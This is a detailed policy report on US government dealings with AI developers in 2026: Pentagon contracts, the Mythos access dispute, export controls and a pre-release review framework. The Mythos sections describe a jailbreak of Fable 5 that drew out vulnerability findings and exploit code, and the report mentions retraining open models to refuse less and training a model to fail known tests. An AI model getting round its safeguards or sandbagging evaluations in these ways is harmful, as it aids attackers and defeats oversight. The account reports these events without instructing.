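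Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the developers' limits. All four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", yet OpenAI and Anthropic claim firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an autonomous system can be an unarmed supply truck or a program that patches software. Still, the developers' public statements gave little idea of how closely their engineers would work with the armed forces.

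OpenAI's amendment of 27 February took this further by placing company engineers inside military organisations, including "combatant commands", the headquarters that run operations in each region. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks, so it is too early to conclude that those companies have less oversight than OpenAI.

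### The May agreements for classified networks

TAG24 listed seven companies in the classified-network deals of 1 May: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) adds an eighth, Oracle. The companies agreed to deploy their technology "for lawful operational use", and the work could include planning missions and choosing targets.

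"Lawful operational use" sounds like "all lawful purposes" and fits Hegseth's January rule, but it is hard to tell more from the phrase alone. OpenAI's contract combines "all lawful purposes" with several exceptions, so the other companies could have negotiated exceptions too. Outsiders can't compare Google's or SpaceX's classified terms with OpenAI's until the text becomes public.

Michael gave a reason unrelated to usage policies for signing so many companies. He told reporters in September that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because the leading developer might change from month to month.

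Not all eight companies can replace Claude, however. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have well-known frontier models of their own, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide data centres and cloud services. The Pentagon is still much better off with three such developers than with one. Any of them that wants stricter terms has less bargaining power, because the Pentagon can give the work to the other two.

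Nvidia and Reflection are in the group partly because of open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. The Pentagon could install one on its classified machines and keep using it even if the developer went bankrupt or changed its mind about military work. It could also retrain the model to refuse less often. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer has no practical way to check what happens on a classified network.

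Open weights therefore give the government unrestricted use without a dispute over refusals or updates. But the government must itself provide the chips, test each version and add safeguards, and it can't expect the developer to notice misuse. Developers have also tended to keep their most capable models closed, so a military that relied only on open ones would probably get weaker performance.

### Moving the Pentagon off Claude

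The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off them and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

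On Monday 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, complicates Michael's account. Several people familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Some called it a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. The Pentagon made its statement only after the BBC asked about this continued use.

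By its own account, the Pentagon finished more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. It is less clear whether it met Michael's, because its statement gave no date on which use had ended, and the week before the statement included days in both September and October. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon gave the trade publication the same statement, but nobody outside the department has confirmed the statement. Read literally, it would also cover the NSA.

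Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that these systems are "not just plug and play". Claude was built into Maven, so staff could not simply switch to another chatbot. Replacing it took about seven months, even though Hegseth had ordered the change and several companies wanted the business. A purchasing rule that lets officials replace a supplier at will is of limited use in an emergency if replacement takes that long.

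Users of unclassified systems also had to wait. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February, but the Pentagon did not add it until 31 August, when it also added Grok. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini was already there.

Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He offered no test results, and he had an incentive to say the change was going well. Another official, speaking anonymously, said that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email, so the difference probably reflects the platform more than the models. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim in May that staff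 had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil.

### Standard contract clauses

Developers that sign separate deals each negotiate their own exceptions. A standard clause would give every supplier the same terms, and the government has worked on several. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" wording is the broadest for the military, but it only instructs Pentagon staff, and he or a later defense secretary could withdraw it.

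The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft would give the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and prohibit the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. A developer in OpenAI's position could accept the licence and still block requests with its classifiers, but under the ban on refusals, that blocking might breach the contract. The agency took comments on the draft into April, and it is unclear whether it has since adopted the clause.

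The Pentagon's contract templates of October 2026 deal with a different subject. They carry out Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. If it doesn't correct the problem, the Pentagon can treat the failure as a breach of an important contract term. The duties can extend to subcontractors.

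These templates give the Pentagon a say in how a model answers. Officials may ask for details of the model's training, content moderation and safeguards, and may require the supplier's acceptable use policy. The Pentagon therefore still expects developers to have usage policies, even though Hegseth does not want those policies to restrict lawful military work. The guidance took effect without a department-wide deadline. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase, so suppliers may end up with different versions.

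### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over Anthropic's two limits more directly than any contract could. If it banned the use of AI for bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, that use would no longer be a "lawful purpose". The ban would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching developers. Michael's objection that unelected executives should not make military policy would not apply to a limit set by Congress.

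The Senate bill with the best-documented contents would do something narrower. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in the autumn of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. Contractors would have to report:

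- who has access to their models' weights and training;
- national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The number of developers the bill covered could depend on how officials measured a contract's value. It would cover all the original developers if officials counted the ceilings of the July 2025 agreements, but might leave some out if they counted only the money committed. Either way, the Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers, but the bill would not determine what the Pentagon may do with their models.

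Gillibrand had introduced another bill, S. 4656, on 2 June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Its official purpose, the "secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence by the Department of Defense", puts more emphasis on the Pentagon's own conduct. The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee the same day, which is the last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

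Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and Gillibrand would then be in the majority. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both totals are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a bill restricting the Pentagon would need either Trump's signature or considerable Republican support.

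The annual defence bill is the most likely way to pass such a rule sooner, because Congress treats it as essential and members often attach other proposals to it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The committees' leaders were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

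The bill was not final at the start of December. Much of the lobbying over AI in November concerned exports of advanced chips to China, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on these exports to the bill. Suppliers cannot know whether the bill will also set terms for the military's use of their models until the negotiators publish their text.

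## The dispute over who could use Mythos, April to July 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its networks while other parts of the government were trying to get Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which the company had decided not to sell to the public. The dispute over Mythos was about which organisations could have access to it, whereas the earlier contract dispute was about what the military could do with a model.

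### Why Anthropic limited Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its skill at hacking came from its general programming ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

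Criminals can use such a search to break into software before a company can use it to fix the flaws, because writing, testing and installing a repair takes time. Anthropic therefore tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it would release models of this class widely only after it had built safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

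Some White House advisers, including David Sacks, suspected that Anthropic also limited the launch because it was short of computing power, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of chips loses less by turning customers away. But in June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public with new safeguards, as it had said it would, which fits its own explanation better.

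Despite the limits, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). The article's sources are a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg had seen.

### Which agencies had it

Axios reported on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The model was also spreading within the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Defense One later reported that parts of the NSA had temporarily lost Mythos 5, which makes the Axios report more credible.

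The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence, helps to protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model but that the agency could not use it. AlterNet's *Top government cybersecurity agency 'left behind' with no access to key software* reported that the Commerce Department could use it.

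Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was discussing wider federal use of Mythos with Anthropic. Eight weeks later, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it on their networks, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company was challenging its exclusion in two courts, so cautious officials had good reason to wait for instructions.

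### The White House's two objections

In late April Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, and one of them confirmed this anonymously to Bloomberg on 29 April.

The people who described the talks to the Wall Street Journal said the officials were concerned about security. They did not say exactly what the officials feared, but one risk is that each new organisation gives outsiders another place where they might get in. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 percent chance, an invented figure, of letting an attacker use its access during the year. The chance of at least one such breach is then about 40 percent with 50 organisations and about 70 percent with 120. If stricter security halved the risk at each organisation,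 the chance with 120 would fall to about 45 percent. Strict entry requirements could therefore offset most of the added risk, although they could not make the programme safe.

There is less evidence for the objection that more users could slow the government's own use, because only one of the Journal's unnamed sources mentioned it. Bloomberg independently confirmed the White House's opposition but relied on the Journal for this objection. Other outlets repeated the claim without adding evidence for it.

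Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, but it denied to Axios that compute was a constraint. Its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom don't settle the disagreement, because they would not add capacity immediately and neither side said how much compute Mythos was using. Anthropic might have had enough compute for ordinary use, while officials might have been thinking of a crisis in which the government would suddenly need much more.

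### How to divide too little capacity

Expanding access to Mythos could leave the government with less capacity than it needs, and protecting the government's share would leave less for the firms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has 100 units of capacity for Mythos. Fifty firms need 80 units and the government needs 15, which leaves 5 to spare. If Anthropic then admits 70 more firms with the same average need, the firms' total need rises to 192 units and total demand rises to 207.

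Anthropic could give every customer the same percentage of the capacity it needs. It could give the government strict priority, filling its requests first and dividing the rest among the firms. Or it could reserve 30 units for the government, twice its normal need, in case its demand surges.

| Rule | Government gets | Firms get | Share of firms' need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 firms, before the expansion | 15 | 80 | 100% |
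| 120 firms, equal rationing | 7.2 | 92.8 | 48% |
| 120 firms, strict priority for the government | 15 | 85 | 44% |
| 120 firms, 30 units reserved for the government | 15, or up to 30 in a surge | 70 | 36% |

Under equal rationing, the government loses more than half of its normal use, so the officials' worry would be reasonable if Anthropic divided capacity this way. Strict priority would prevent that loss with little effect on the firms. Because the government is a small customer in this example, serving it in full lowers the firms' share only from 48 to 44 percent.

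The original 50 firms lose the most under strict priority. Their use drops from 80 units to about 35, almost entirely because of the 70 newcomers. All the firms together get only 5 units more than before, so the expansion mostly moves capacity from old partners to new ones. The expansion could still improve security, because a water company's first scan of its software may find worse flaws than a large technology company's hundredth scan.

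Holding capacity in reserve for emergencies is expensive. On a normal day, 15 of the 30 units sit idle while firms get barely a third of what they need, and Anthropic earns nothing from the idle units unless the government pays for them. Anthropic could reduce the cost by lending the spare units to firms on condition that the government can take them back at once. Firms could use them for work such as scanning old code for flaws, which, unlike responding to an attack, can usually wait a few hours.

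Refusing to admit the 70 firms leaves them without access to Mythos. If the White House cared only about its own service, it could have asked for priority instead, since AI companies can give computing priority to particular users, such as the government, as the Journal noted. The concern about compute therefore doesn't justify blocking the expansion unless Anthropic was unable or unwilling to offer that priority, and there is no report that it was. This argument doesn't apply to the security objection, because giving the government priority wouldn't prevent a breach.

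### The June expansion

The opposition kept the programme small only briefly. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number in the April plan. They were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. 9to5Mac (2026) put the new total at around 200 and, citing the Financial Times, said the expansion reportedly included Samsung and NATO.

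Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say that the White House had approved the list. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. It is unclear whether these requirements, the prospect of more capacity or something else overcame the April objections.

One week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers redirected requests that looked like hacking to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of customers to prevent misuse of Mythos 5.

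### Why access stopped on 12 June

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

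Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was now restricted by both the Pentagon, which considered the company too dangerous for the government's own use, and the Commerce Department, which considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

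The immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

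Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the demonstration it had seen involved minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same task and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline.

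Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. The administration said, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. An official who believed that might reasonably have worried less about this jailbreak than about how the company would handle a worse one.

But the jailbreak doesn't explain the suspension of Mythos 5 very well, because its users already had a version with fewer safeguards and so had much less need for a jailbreak. The danger with Mythos 5 was that the wrong people might be using it, which reportedly worried officials too. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions a concern that a China-linked group had gained access, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to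 some US companies* (2026) says officials thought some partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

If that was the reason, the order was poorly targeted. The government could have asked Anthropic to remove the suspect partner, but it barred citizens of every foreign country. The order also named only the two newest models. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, some early Glasswing members kept using Mythos Preview, even though that model's ability to find vulnerabilities had led Anthropic to limit access.

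### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which governs what technology American companies may send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that law to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions cited in the letter: a regulation on exports for military intelligence use by a set of countries that includes China and Russia, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The regulation is an odd basis for barring Canadian civilians from using Fable 5, and Commerce did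 not say in the letter what military intelligence use the models served.

A more basic problem was whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology in this sense, but an ordinary user gets only answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code.

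The Commerce Department's earlier decisions favour Anthropic. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that access to a model's answers may eventually transfer some of the technology. In a process called "distillation", a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rules do not cover finished programs. That is a good argument about the existing regulations, but Congress could still write a new law covering access to models.

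Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, whether it had tested competing models by the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic had complied, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

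### How more than 100 organisations got it back

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily after the order. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to people quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick instead.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. Semafor counted more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies, and GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* cites a source saying many were Fortune 500 firms. Anthropic described them as US organisations that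 operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 27 June, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was not publicly clear which organisations were listed.

The first order had created a practical problem because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality. It could check which organisation an account belonged to, so the annex listed organisations whose foreign employees could use Mythos 5. The letter also allowed Anthropic's own foreign staff to use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a bank on it could suddenly lose access without having done anything wrong.

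Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why the government needed to shut the model down over a narrow bypass.

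Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, without giving an amount. The offer did not include priority service for agencies using Mythos for their own work.

Not everyone who had been due to receive Mythos 5 got it immediately after the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only for US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on the other domestic and foreign partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them access, but it had just lost its two best products for more than two weeks and had an incentive to ask first. The government could therefore influence who got the model without issuing another order.

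In October Anthropic reorganised access again. Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers, which include a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to the "Specialized Access" tier.

### Who paid for the limits

There is a good case for some limit on Mythos, because a model that can find flaws in every major operating system could do enormous damage. Anthropic itself argued for restricting it. But a limit helps only if defenders use the extra time to fix their flaws. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without strong safeguards. A water company that never got Mythos would then face attackers with equally good tools while its own flaws remained unfixed.

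The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Anthropic said that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so adding members would not necessarily have made software safer at the same rate. But many of the new members maintained widely used software and could repair their own code, so excluding such an organisation leaves fewer people to find and repair flaws.

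The June order also burdened ordinary firms. Some had built Fable 5 into their products or internal tools, sometimes through software that switched automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every system that might still send requests to the suspended models, including indirectly. Firms could switch to Opus 4.8, but they might first have to check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed it.

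American decisions about Mythos hurt allied countries, which had no say in them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the June list contained only American organisations. The original order had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Excluding allies also hurts American security, because American hospitals and agencies use software that foreign companies maintain. If a German vendor can't find a flaw in its program, the flaw remains in every American copy.

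The concern about the South Korean provider suggests there was reason to treat some foreign partners more cautiously, which is a reason to vet each organisation and remove any that fails. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the June clearance "a practical interim step" in remarks carried by Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. She warned that the longer American companies lacked a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up.

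## Government access before release, since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show new models to the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review compulsory. Lawfare found it unclear what law would have let the president require it.

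A later draft, from May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order allows up to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier text, called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

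### What the order provides

The programme covers only the danger of hacking. Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, but Defense One and most commentators take it to include deciding which models cross it.

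A developer can decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has written. The order attaches no duties to the label, but the label could matter later if Congress or an agency did. Skadden thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Under the rest of Section 3, a developer may choose to ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to select the trusted partners. The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the use of the model, but leaves the details to a separate framework.

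These protections are limited because, under the order's closing provisions, nobody can enforce it against the government in court. If an official leaked a developer's trade secrets, the developer would have to rely on other law or on a nondisclosure agreement with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Developers that take part may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

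The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This limits only what officials can do under that section and did not affect export-control law, the basis for the June suspension.

### One model from first test to release

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 April 2027.

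On 11 January the developer asks the government whether Heron is likely to be covered. Officials can hardly answer without testing Heron, so they need some access before the 30-day period begins. The order sets no time limit for this step. On 1 February the NSA's director decides that Heron is covered. The developer learns the result but may not learn which tasks Heron performed or how close it came to the threshold, because the test is classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

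The 30-day period can start on 2 March. The developer gives officials a near-final version of Heron, and they test how well it finds and exploits software flaws. During the same weeks, the developer proposes 60 partner organisations and officials object to eight. The order calls for collaboration but does not explain how to settle a disagreement, so formally the developer can admit all 60.

On 1 April the partners receive Heron and begin looking for flaws in their own software. The developer releases Heron to the public on 3 May. The developer could have picked an earlier or later date, since the order requires no minimum period between the partners' access and the public's.

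If Heron's developer needed March for its own safety tests, the government's 30-day period does not delay Heron, and Sacks is right. If Heron was ready on 2 March, the partners and probably the public get it up to a month late. Thirty days is the maximum, so officials could finish in ten days.

Suppose that on 20 March the testers find that Heron can break into the control systems of a common type of power station. They can ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) likewise says that the order gives the government no power to approve or block launches. Officials would need another law to force a delay. A developer might reasonably hesitate to join the voluntary programme if it expected officials to use what they learned there to force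 one.

### The framework that the White House kept private

A White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials went over the finished version with industry staff at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that those attending, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to the arrangement.

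The White House did not publish the framework, so most public information about it comes from people who spoke anonymously to Axios. They said the government would keep models in high-security environments during the review, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Several parts of the administration would take part in each review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release.

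Tests are more useful on near-final models, because further training can change what a model can do. But a developer that waits until its model is nearly finished has less of its own work left to do during the 30 days. Officials have therefore made the tests more accurate but also made delays more likely.

The framework also seems to define a covered model differently from the order. Axios' sources said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Those risks could include help with biological weapons, which the order's test of hacking ability doesn't measure. But the framework excludes open-weight models, while the order does not.

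That exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after launch but cannot recall copies of an open one, so testing before release is arguably more valuable for open models. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, since it spares American open-weight developers a burden their Chinese competitors would not face. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might still extend the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

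A White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hiding the test itself makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. These reasons do not apply to the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing partners. Semafor noted that companies not briefed by officials would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

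Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The large developers have read the rules and can plan their launches around them, while a start-up approaching the threshold has to guess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still not public.

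### Gold Eagle and the choice of trusted partners

In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and industry would jointly find and counter cyber threats. That Friday CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations received frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Quartz (2026), summarising CNBC's report, wrote that one source said Gold Eagle would create a central government body to decide which partners could take part in new launches. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would then need government approval for their members.

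A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. The official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The remarks appear in *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek article on the CNBC report.

The text of the order supports the official. Quartz called Gold Eagle a clearinghouse, and the order does create an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. But the clearinghouse's listed tasks are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes, not to choose who may use a model. The developer and the government select partners together under a separate provision, Section 3.

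CNBC's sources may still have accurately described what happened in practice. OpenAI had announced that, in response to government requests, it would offer its new models only to trusted partners, and Anthropic had just spent weeks negotiating the return of Mythos 5. If officials object to a proposed partner and the developer removes it, both sides can call the decision voluntary. The only clear test of whether it was voluntary would be what happened when a developer admitted a partner over the government's objection, and there is no public example.

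It is also unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

### Who takes part and what was delayed

In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said he wanted access to "all the models" and added "and we're going to take advantage of that". He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his comments did not show that the programme was fully running.

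Attendance at the August meeting is therefore the best available guide to which companies take part, although agreeing to a framework does not mean a company has handed over a model. The administration has been much more open about a separate White House accord on companies' internal safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that after a meeting on 3 December the administration named SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and published deadlines, including one for hiring an outside auditor by the end of the month. It could presumably publish a similar list for the pre-release programme without revealing anything about the classified test.

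It is not publicly known whether the 30-day window has delayed any release. The June export controls took two Anthropic models off the market, but they had a different legal basis. The closest case is OpenAI's restricted launch. If it included GPT-5.6, which was released publicly in July, the delay to that model probably lasted only weeks. Developers also held back models that year for their own safety reasons, so outsiders cannot assume that the government caused a late release.

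An agency that needs a model for daily work still has to wait for security approval and a contract, even if another agency tested the model before launch. Federal customers, for example, got GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's approved government service in August, after its public release.

### Whether a company can refuse

The programme is legally voluntary for developers, but the government buys their products, decides which suppliers the Pentagon may use and controls exports. The companies most likely to have a covered model also tend to have the most federal business. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all had agreements with the Pentagon for classified networks by the August meeting. The day after that meeting, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

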